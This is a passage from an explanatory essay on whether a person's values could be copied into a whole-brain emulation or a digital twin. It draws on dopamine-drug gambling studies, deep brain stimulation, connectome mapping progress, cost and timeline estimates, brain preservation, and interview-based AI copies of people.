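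*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes how someone who has had enough of one food can still find another appealing. The first food's value in the orbitofrontal cortex falls while the second's does not, which encourages a varied diet. These older structures also seem to contribute to pleasures unrelated to survival. *The pleasures of sad music* reports an imaging study in which the hypothalamus, the lower part of the striatum and a dopamine-producing area of the brainstem interacted while people listened to music. The nurse's love for her daughter presumably draws on all of these systems, although no experiment has traced a particular person's love through them.

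### What a wiring map records

A connectome would capture much of this, and researchers can estimate a connection's strength from the size of the synapse. But electron microscopes show shapes, and two synapses with different receptor proteins can look the same.

| Part of valuing | What a wiring map records | What else an emulation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values | Connections, and rough estimates of their strength | Receptor types and the electrical properties of each kind of cell |
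| Dopamine signal | Where dopamine neurons send their branches | How much dopamine they release, and which receptors the receiving cells have |
| Drives | The circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Receptors for hormones and other slow signals, and the current levels of those signals |
| Update rules | The result of past learning | How activity changes a synapse, including the part that gene activity and new proteins play |

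Better microscopy could fill in some of the last column. In expansion microscopy, technicians swell the tissue in a gel so that an ordinary light microscope can show fine detail. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that technicians can also label particular molecules this way. Present methods can label up to about twenty kinds of molecule in the same piece of tissue, over several rounds of staining. Update rules are harder to recover, because they describe change over time and a scan of dead tissue captures a single moment.

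Nobody knows how many of these details a copy could get slightly wrong before the person's values changed. The closest evidence comes from patients whose treatment altered the brain's chemistry or electrical activity without rewiring it.

### Dopamine drugs and gambling

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some of these patients develop an impulse control disorder, repeatedly giving in to an urge despite serious harm to themselves or their families. This surprised doctors because people with Parkinson's have a reputation for caution. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* lists "industrious, punctual, inflexible" among the usual descriptions of them.

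The largest study of the problem is DOMINION, in which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a summary for doctors, says that the study had a manufacturer's support and that the researchers chose patients at random from those attending scheduled clinic visits. They interviewed them about gambling, sexual behaviour, buying and binge eating. About 17 per cent of the patients on an agonist had at least one of the four disorders, against 7 per cent of those who weren't. MDedge, a medical news site, reported the separate figures from an early conference presentation:

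| Disorder | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The published paper reported gambling in 5.0 per cent of all patients, which is higher than either conference figure. The two analyses must therefore have counted gambling differently, so the ratio is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

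DOMINION observed patients at one point in time and did not assign their drugs at random, so patients who were already more impulsive might have been more likely to get an agonist. Other evidence makes it hard to explain the whole difference that way. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent against 6.9, and the disorders became more common among agonist users over two years. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a French study that followed 411 patients, 260 took an agonist and had no such disorder at the start, and 52 per cent of them developed one. Patients who have not yet started treatment show no more of these symptoms than healthy people. The strongest evidence is that the urges usually fade when patients reduce or stop the drug. *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine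 Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* (Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues, 2014) cites reports that 80 per cent of patients with a gambling disorder recovered fully or partly after stopping the agonist, cutting the dose substantially or switching to another.

The likely mechanism involves receptor type and the update rule, two of the things that a wiring map omits. Pirritano and colleagues explain that these drugs bind far more strongly to D3 receptors, which are common in the brain's reward areas, than to D2 receptors, which are associated mainly with movement. As for the update rule, untreated patients tend to learn poorly from rewards and normally from punishments, and starting an agonist reverses this. A patient who learns a lot from each win and little from each loss will come to overvalue slot machines, even if the first visit to a casino was nothing special. In one study,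 half of the patients who developed a disorder did so more than 23 months after starting the drug, which fits a slow change in what they had learned to want.

An emulation with a similar error in its reward system could behave just like the nurse for a year and then begin to gamble away her daughter's university fund. But about 83 per cent of the DOMINION patients on an agonist had none of the four disorders, even though a daily drug that acts throughout the brain is a fairly large disturbance. Most people's values withstand much chemical interference, but nobody can yet predict which people's values will change.

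### Mr B. and Johnny Cash

A change of taste can also be quick and oddly specific. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr B., who had had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum central to reward. The stimulation, followed by therapy, reduced his score on a standard 40-point symptom scale from 33 to 8. He felt so much more confident that he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

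He had never cared much about music, though he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs for decades. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

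This is a single case, and nobody tested Mr B. by switching the stimulator on and off without telling him. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the nucleus accumbens might itself encode musical preferences, or that the stimulation changed a wider network that handles rhythm and pitch. They also consider a more ordinary explanation, that Mr B. had become bolder and Cash suited his new self-image. They reject the idea that the music was a new obsession, because he enjoyed it and felt no distress when he couldn't listen.

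If the old taste came back within a battery's lifetime, the connections behind it were presumably there all along. A wiring map of Mr B.'s brain might then have looked much the same whichever music he preferred at the time. An emulation built from the map alone, without the stimulator, would probably prefer the Rolling Stones. Its builders would have to decide whether that was a mistake, and Mr B. II might well have said it was.

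### Update rules and frozen emulations

Brains change on several timescales at once. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the equations for that are well established. Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken over about a second. Lasting changes in their strength take minutes to hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The slower the process, the less neuroscientists know about it, because slower processes depend on longer chains of chemical reactions, including those that control which genes a cell uses.

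Most models of whole brains leave out the slow processes. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for a brain emulation: it must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include different cell types and run at the speed at which neurons fire. The standard does not require learning, so a frozen emulation could meet it. Such an emulation of the nurse might greet her daughter convincingly and answer a question or two, but within minutes it would lose track of the conversation. It would be very strange to say that it loved her daughter as the nurse does, even if it said only things the nurse would say.

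Adding update rules would fix this, but slightly wrong ones would bring a different problem. People can lose a surprising amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment activity tolerates a lot of damage. Learning and emotion seem more delicate. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, tranquillisers such as Valium impair the formation of memories, and a night without sleep makes it harder to retain what one learned the day before. So an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably remain coherent and recognisable, but might change over time like someone on a long course of a drug. (It might also do something worse, because a computer model can enter states that a living brain never could.)

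Most of the differences between people probably lie in their connections, while the rules for changing those connections are largely the same in everyone. If so, researchers would only need to work out most of the rules once. Genetic differences would still matter somewhat, since variation in a single gene, COMT, which affects the breakdown of dopamine, measurably affects how people think.

### A toy example

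The numbers in this example are invented, and real brains do not store values as two simple figures like these. Suppose the nurse values company at 1.0 and solitary work at 0.9. These figures match the reward she gets from each, so further experience does not change them. Her emulation starts with the same two values, but an error in its reward system makes solitary work 20 per cent too rewarding, so each spell of it gives a reward of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The learning rate is 0.1.

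The first time the emulation works alone, it expects 0.9 and receives 1.08. It raises its estimate by a tenth of the 0.18 error, to 0.918. After n spells of solitary work, the estimate is 1.08 − 0.18 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Updates | Value of company | Value of solitary work | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | Company |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.962 | Company |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.994 | Company |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.003 | Solitary work |
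| 20 | 1.000 | 1.058 | Solitary work |

The preference reverses at the eighth update. A test on the first day or after the seventh update would have found nothing wrong.

A small difference in the size of the error can determine whether the preference reverses. With a 10 per cent error, the reward would be 0.99 and solitary work would never overtake company. With a 12 per cent error, it would overtake company, but only after 25 updates. An error in the learning rate alone would not affect the preference here, because it changes how fast an estimate moves but not where it ends up. How exact a copy must be therefore depends on how close in strength the original's preferences were. The nurse's love for her daughter is presumably much stronger than its rivals, and would survive errors that could easily change how she likes to spend a free evening.

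The example also assumes that the emulation still works alone sometimes. If it chose only what it currently valued most, it would always seek company and never discover that it had come to enjoy solitude. A frozen emulation would also keep the nurse's preference, because its learning rate is zero.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

No team is likely to measure everything in the table of missing details, but engineers can use machine learning to work around the gaps. They put an adjustable component in place of each unknown process and train it until the whole model works well. They have already fitted some models of fruit fly brains partly this way, adjusting unknown settings until the model did a task or reproduced the fly's behaviour.

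According to an argument from 2026, this will tend to make a copy more capable without making it more human. Suppose that engineers know how the nurse's neurons fire but not how they learn. Many learning rules would let the emulation pick up the routines of a new ward, but few would resemble the human one. Engineers could easily test whether it had learned the routines, but would find it much harder to test whether it had learned them as she would have, or had come to feel the same about the patients. Training would therefore favour any rule that worked. The result might match the nurse almost perfectly for half a minute, then become steadily less like her as a non-human learning rule altered connections that the scanner had copied correctly. Training it to imitate people might not help much, since language models can imitate people quite well and still respond to new situations in ways that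 people wouldn't.

Whether a trained component learns the brain's own rule or a substitute depends on what engineers train it to do. If it must predict how real neurons change under thousands of conditions, it can't use just any useful rule. Each measurement rules out some of the alternatives, and an accurate connectome rules out more. The component would need to imitate only the effects that make a difference to what the brain does, not every molecule in the cell. Engineers could also hold back some of the measurements and check whether the component predicts them, which is a fair test of which kind of rule it has learned.

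This is a good reply in principle, but most of the measurements it requires don't exist. Researchers can grow human neurons in a dish and stimulate them, but those cells have no hormones, sleep or daily activity to respond to. Nobody can follow individual synapses for days in a living person, because the methods that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of single neurons across the human brain may never be possible. Researchers can record fast electrical activity directly in animals and some patients, so careful training could probably fill many gaps there without harm. For the slow processes that determine what a person comes to want, the outcome described in the 2026 argument is likelier at present.

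### Testing a copy when the original is gone

Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so testers could not compare the nurse directly with her emulation. They would have to collect everything they wanted to know about her before the scan.

Researchers could start by asking the person being emulated to make several hundred choices, then asking her to make them again some weeks later. The emulation's dispositions would pass if it departed from her answers about as often as she did herself, for example on 8 per cent of the questions. The engineers would have to build the emulation without seeing her answers, because otherwise they could train it to repeat them. The questions should also include situations she had never met and some in which two values conflict, such as when a dying patient wants the truth and the family begs her to withhold it.

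Asking the emulation whether its values had changed would be a weak test. In Psychiatric Times, the neurologist Joseph Friedman describes patients who began gambling excessively while taking dopamine agonists, some of whom had never gambled before. They did not find their behaviour strange, connect it with the drug or mention it unless he asked. An emulation with a faulty reward system might just as sincerely say that it felt like its old self. The daughter's opinion would also help, but it could not settle the question, because relatives and patients often disagree about these symptoms.

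A good enough imitation might pass all of these tests, so testers would also want to check whether the emulation made choices in the same way as the nurse. They could record her brain activity while she chose and look for the same patterns in the emulation. They could also change the emulation's state and see whether it responded as she would. After the simulated equivalent of a large meal, it should value food less but still want to talk to the nurse's daughter. A simulated dose of a dopamine agonist should shift its learning towards rewards and away from punishments, as the real drug does in patients. These tests are harder to fake than a questionnaire, because nothing in a model that had only learned what the nurse tends to say would make it respond correctly to a drug she never took.

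Slow changes would be the hardest to test for. The emulation in the toy example would pass every test until its eighth update, and the Parkinson's patients' urges often took well over a year to develop. Testers would need to know how the nurse's own values would have developed over the same period, which they could not observe once she was gone.

Experiments on mice could provide part of the answer. Researchers could scan and emulate half of a large group of mice, let the other half live on, and give both groups the same experiences for several months. If the two groups' preferences changed in similar ways, that would be good evidence that the update rules were right for mice. It would be weaker evidence about people, and it would not show whether the rules were right for the nurse in particular.

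Testers could also run many copies of her emulation, each with slightly different update rules, to cover the range the measurements left open. If nearly all the copies still rang her daughter every evening after five simulated years, uncertainty about the rules would matter little for that value. If half had stopped, the result from any single copy would be unreliable. This method could not detect an error all the copies shared. If emulations are conscious, it would also be hard to justify creating hundreds of them for a test.

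A scan that left the nurse alive would let testers compare her directly with the emulation, though no known method can scan a living brain in anything close to the necessary detail. But she and the emulation would start to have different experiences within the hour. If they disagreed about God five years later, testers would have to work out whether the copy had been inaccurate or whether different lives had changed two people who began with the same values.

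## How far has the technology come, and when could a human brain be emulated?

No laboratory can yet make such a comparison, even for a worm. The best models of whole nervous systems are partial emulations, which capture some of a brain's workings but not a whole mind. They reproduce a few behaviours, such as crawling towards food or responding to sugar, and the leading ones cannot learn.

Zanichelli and colleagues judge progress by how much of an animal's wiring researchers have mapped, how many of its neurons they can record at once, and what a model built from those data can do. The table gives their figures for mapping and recording.

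| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, from several animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, and in a male the nerve cord too | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About one million |
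| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Recordings last minutes or hours, and those that cover the most neurons usually sample too slowly to show each time a neuron fires.

### The worm

Researchers published the first wiring map of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. Critics of emulation often ask why nobody has faithfully emulated the worm forty years later. Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its width every second, and its body twists into shapes that current software can't track.

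The map also leaves out some of the signalling between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that activated worm neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses. Wiring also varies between individuals. In two worms of the same age, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ, so a map of one worm only partly describes another.

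The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It places a model of 136 neurons in a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense next. The simulated worm crawls towards food in the same zigzag as a real one. Its builders checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and estimated settings for the rest from those of similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Other settings might have fitted those recordings equally well.

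BAAIWorm covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and its connections are fixed. Unlike a real worm, BAAIWorm cannot learn to like a smell that has come with food, which is one of the simplest kinds of learned value.

Other researchers have trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity without modeling its biology. With recordings from 284 worms, the best networks predict about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

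### The zebrafish larva

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain through a microscope while the fish is alive. In one project they recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larva for two hours as it responded to moving patterns, flashes and changes in light. They then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope to map its wiring. Schons expected the map to be finished in 2026 and put the cost of the work since 2019 at more than $10 million. Having both the recording and the wiring map of the same brain lets researchers test how much of a neuron's behaviour they can predict from its wiring.

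So far, zebrafish models mostly cover single circuits. One used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons to predict how strongly different groups of cells respond to eye position. Another, simZFish, links a simplified visual circuit to a simulated body. A robot with the same controller could hold its place in moving water by sight. Neither model could hunt, learn or choose companions, all of which real larvae do as they grow.

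A third group trained a network to predict activity across the whole brain of the recorded fish. Training it first on data from two other fish did not improve its predictions. This is a single early result, but it matters because emulating a human brain would almost certainly require combining data from many people.

### The fruit fly

The fly has the most complete map of any animal with legs. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it in 2024 to build a model of the whole brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge it has built up, and fires when it reaches a threshold. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, every neuron had the same settings, and one rule set the strength of every connection:

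strength from neuron j to neuron i = k × (number of synapses from j to i)

The strength is negative if neuron j inhibits others, and k is a single constant that the researchers found by trial and error. Surprisingly, this was enough to predict how some circuits behave. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that trigger feeding, much as it does in real flies. The model also predicted parts of the grooming circuit.

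But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model does not fly, socialise, learn or sing. Its settings also do not change with hunger, so it would presumably respond to sugar the same way however much it had eaten.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the simulated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours.

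According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), Eon's software turns events such as touching food into currents in the matching sensory neurons. Activity then spreads through the connectome, and the software reads the output of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. Two of these control turning, one sets forward speed and one extends the mouthparts. The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. A separate model supplies the visual signals, and its developers acknowledge that this part is unfinished.

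A command to turn or speed up does not specify how to move six legs, so much of the walking must have come from the software between brain and body. In a living fly, the nerve cord does much of the work of coordinating the legs, but the brain map Eon used does not include it. Outsiders could not check how much the connecting software contributed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published code for the existing brain model but not for the new link to the body. Shiu works for Eon and owns shares in it, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose in the 2025 report. He is one of its five authors.

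Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading such a link can be. They connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless" because the trained network had learned to produce good walking from signals unrelated to walking.

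This means that a convincing video is weak evidence, though it does not show that Eon's fly works the same way, since Eon says that the behaviours come from the connectome's own activity. A better test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the fly still walked and fed. If it did, those behaviours would not depend on the connectome's specific wiring.

By September 2026, a new map of a male fly's nervous system had made it easier to connect a brain model to a body. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon had it "playing" video games. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run from sensation through the brain to movement. The simulated fly in one popular video had been overtrained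 on a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

### Mice and people

Researchers have modelled only parts of a mouse brain, such as a column of about 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Eon told reporters in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. Nobody has mapped one, so Eon would have to either map one very quickly or rely heavily on guesswork.

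In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It used about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI systems, and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. But the model's wiring came from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and each neuron had only 600 synapses on average, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. Schons says that the scan was of the author's own brain, but it would have missed nearly all the connections that distinguish his brain from other people's.

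The shortage of recordings may be harder to overcome than the shortage of maps. The best optical methods sample about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second, about 860,000 times as many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same project, estimates that data collection has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 85 years, and physical limits might well stop progress first.

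Schons therefore expects researchers to infer how neurons in large brains behave from their shape, connections and molecules. They would first learn the relationship in small animals, where they can measure both structure and activity. He calls this approach speculative. Much of what the nurse's emulation did would then depend on how neurons like hers usually behave.

### What a mouse map would cost

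In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. According to Schons, it expected imaging to take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Schons now thinks a team could complete the map in about five years for $100 million.

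Proofreading accounts for most of the earlier estimate because people must correct the tracing software when it splits one neuron into several pieces or merges separate neurons into one. A person may need 40 hours or more to correct a single mouse neuron, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to score whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a real neuron. Schons says that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

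E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a random combination of proteins that shows up as a distinctive colour under the microscope. If two fragments on either side of a damaged section have the same colour, they probably belong to the same cell.

The colours require a light microscope, which normally cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by swelling the tissue. When tissue swells to 20 times its original width, details that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. The method also doesn't need expensive electron microscopes.

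An 80-fold saving would reduce Wellcome's proofreading cost to about $90–260 million. Adding its original imaging cost would bring the total to roughly $290–560 million. Schons's $100 million figure therefore depends on much cheaper imaging as well as better tracing. Later in the same essay, he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which seems easier to defend. No one has tested either figure on a whole mouse brain. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

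### From a mouse brain to a human one

A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scales the imaging up to a human brain. Its author relied heavily on the AI model Claude for estimates and writing, so the sums are worth checking. For electron microscopes they are:

mouse: 20 microscopes × 4 years = 80 microscope-years

human: 80 × 2,400 = 192,000, or about 190,000 microscope-years

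The factor of 2,400 is the ratio between the volumes of a human brain (1.2 million cubic millimetres) and a mouse brain (500). Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in this detail. The memo describes the scan as if it had already happened, but its author later acknowledges that no mouse connectome exists, so the figure is best read as a calculation. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ points. A very good microscope records 100 to 200 million points a second, so one machine would need about 80 to 160 years.

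Wellcome's plan to run 20 microscopes for five years comes to 100 microscope-years for a mouse brain, which would scale to 240,000 for a human brain. The brain volumes listed by Zanichelli and colleagues also allow a human-to-mouse ratio from about 2,200 to 3,600. If the extremes are combined, a human brain might need from 170,000 to nearly 600,000 microscope-years. Even at the memo's central figure, the work would take 10,000 microscopes 19 years.

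Expansion microscopy currently looks slower still. One leading method imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The memo reduces this to 16,000 by assuming an existing type of microscope that works 56 times faster, and puts the equipment cost at about $4 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate assumes that the faster microscope can match the detail of the slower one, and it cannot yet resolve enough detail to trace neurons.

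It also covers only one round of staining, which labels four to six kinds of molecule. An emulation that required the positions of several dopamine receptors, along with other receptors and channels, would need more rounds. Four rounds would raise the total to about 64,000 microscope-years.

Images of a whole human brain would fill one to three zettabytes, depending on how much data researchers keep for each point. (A zettabyte is a billion terabytes.) The connectome, or map of the brain's wiring, would fit in roughly two petabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of that space, if each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses takes about 100 bits to describe, as the memo assumes.

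Tracing would also have to become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price per neuron must fall to one cent to bring the cost of a human map down to about a billion dollars. The 165-fold fall to $100 took around four decades, and reaching one cent would require a further 10,000-fold fall.

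### Running the model

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data, though still a large one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations a second. Such estimates are rough. For a mouse brain, they give about 10¹⁴ operations a second in one version of their report and 50 to 100 times as many in another.

According to the 2026 memo, one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. This agrees well with the report's memory estimate of one to three petabytes, which would fill about 12,500 to 37,500 of these chips. The two sources agree less well on speed. An H100 performs at most about 67 trillion operations a second of the relevant kind, so 20,000 of them would provide only about 13 per cent of the speed the report requires. The memo's estimate makes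 up the difference by assuming that the software can skip idle synapses. That is plausible, since most neurons are quiet most of the time, but nobody has shown that it works for an accurate model of a human brain.

At the memo's prices, running the chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $175–700 million a year for an emulation running continuously. Keeping the nurse's emulation running would therefore take far more money than her daughter's university fund. But the emulation might run up to five times faster than a living brain, which would lower the cost of each hour it experienced, and computing will probably get cheaper.

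The figures could also be too low. They are based on modelling each neuron as a point or a few connected compartments, and they mostly leave out the update rules, the spread of hormones and neuromodulators, and the non-neuronal cells that may affect how a brain works. If a person's values depend on those processes in detail, the computer would have to model them too.

### When forecasters expect it

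The largest survey of specialists gives much later dates for emulation than the people building the field do. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about the physical basis of memory and the prospects for emulation. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but they did not agree on which details matter. The respondents' median dates appear below with the other forecasts.

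| Forecaster | Small animals | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 neuroscientists (median) | Worm, about 2045 | About 2065 | About 2125 |
| Schons | Fly or fish, in three to eight years | 2030s | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Eon Systems | Claims a fly already | By about 2028 | No date |
| 2026 memo | No date | No date | Mid-2040s at the earliest, without advanced AI |

The median neuroscientist in the survey expects a worm to be emulated at about the time Schons hopes a human will be. They probably differ partly because the survey asked when people thought emulation would happen, while Schons gives what he calls optimistic dates. His dates assume that work on small brains succeeds first and that someone pays about a billion dollars to emulate a mouse and tens of billions to emulate a human, far more than the field now receives.

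Each group also has its own biases. Schons spent more than a year on the subject and consulted more than 50 researchers, but people who work on emulation are presumably more hopeful about it than most. Eon needs investors, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. Few of the 312 neuroscientists are likely to have studied the engineering closely, and forecasts of events about a century away are little more than informed guesses. Nearly four decades after Merkle's forecast, nobody has mapped even a mouse brain, which is a reason for caution.

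Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work as much as some readers expect, because chemical reactions and processes in living tissue take time no matter how good the software is. The memo's author agrees that the physical steps set a limit, but expects advanced AI to arrive before emulation and then shorten the work to perhaps a year.

Even the earliest dates forecast for human emulation are too early for someone who hopes to carry their own values over. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic and not preserve anyone's personality. That is level 4 on the 2008 roadmap, and the nurse needs at least level 5. The memo's author also reads Schons's forecast as describing a frozen emulation, which could not learn. Schons gives no date for an emulation of a particular person and calls it "another step up the speculation ladder".

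### Preserving a brain until the technology is ready

Someone who expects to die before human brains can be emulated could arrange for technicians to preserve their brain. The technicians would aim to stop decay soon after death and keep the structure intact so that a later generation could scan it. The usual research method is chemical fixation, which is also the first step laboratories take before electron microscopy. Technicians pump a chemical such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels, and it holds proteins in place by forming bonds between them.

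In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a way to make fixed brains last longer. After fixation, they slowly added antifreeze and cooled the brain to about −135°C, turning it into a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals. Electron microscope images of rabbit and pig brains treated this way showed well-preserved synapses. The method can't revive anyone biologically, because the fixative permanently stops the cells from working. It could only help someone content to return as an emulation.

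Preservation keeps a brain's structure but stops all its electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and those patients usually wake with their memories and characters. So whatever stores a person's values must survive at least a short pause. Chemical fixation may not preserve all of it, though. Fixation holds most proteins in place, but it can alter them or let smaller molecules escape, and nobody knows which of these molecules an emulation would need. Human brains also start to deteriorate within minutes of death, so results from carefully prepared laboratory animals may not apply to someone who dies unexpectedly at home.

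The surveyed neuroscientists' median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could in theory provide enough information for an emulation was about 40 per cent. Emil Kendziorra, who co-wrote the survey, founded a company that preserves people after death. This is a reason to look carefully at how the questions were worded, though it does not make the answers wrong.

There is a good argument for waiting even if a scanner becomes available sooner. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the first scan misses a molecule that turns out to matter, nobody can scan that brain again. The 2026 memo recommends emulating at least one whole mouse, and preferably many, before scanning any person. A brain could be stored until those results are available, but its owner would be relying on an organisation to keep it cold for decades and on later generations to pay for the scan.

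Another problem with waiting is that preservation could keep the nurse's love for her daughter exactly as it was, but the daughter might die before an emulation could run. She is sixteen now. If an emulation of her mother first ran in 2048, she would be about 38 and might well be glad to hear from it. If it first ran in 2125, when the median neuroscientist expects human emulation, she would be 115 if she were still alive.

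## Could values be copied from a person's words and behaviour instead?

The nurse's daughter would not have to wait until 2125 for a copy of some kind. Engineers can already make a behavioural copy, a model that imitates someone based on what they have said and done. The simplest method is to give a language model a record of the person, such as an interview transcript, and tell it to answer as they would. Engineers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on such records, which changes its internal settings. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. An emulation might also use machine learning, to fill gaps in a brain scan, but a digital twin is made without a scan.

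### Copies made from a two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made AI copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours, first asking for the story of their life. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

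In the current version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 plays every participant. The researchers hid the answers it had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often each method's predictions matched a person's survey answers and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far they were from the person's choices in the games.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
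|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer, or its average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, copies based on the fullest record closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Studies of digital twins often divide a copy's accuracy by the person's consistency, which gives 92 per cent here. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same scale, so such figures mean little without a baseline.

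The copies' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The model also used its general knowledge of people. For instance, it could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

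The results of the games are more worrying for anyone who wants to copy values. People had to choose whether to keep money, share it or trust someone else with it, and the interviews didn't help predict their choices. No copy that worked from a record alone did better than guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

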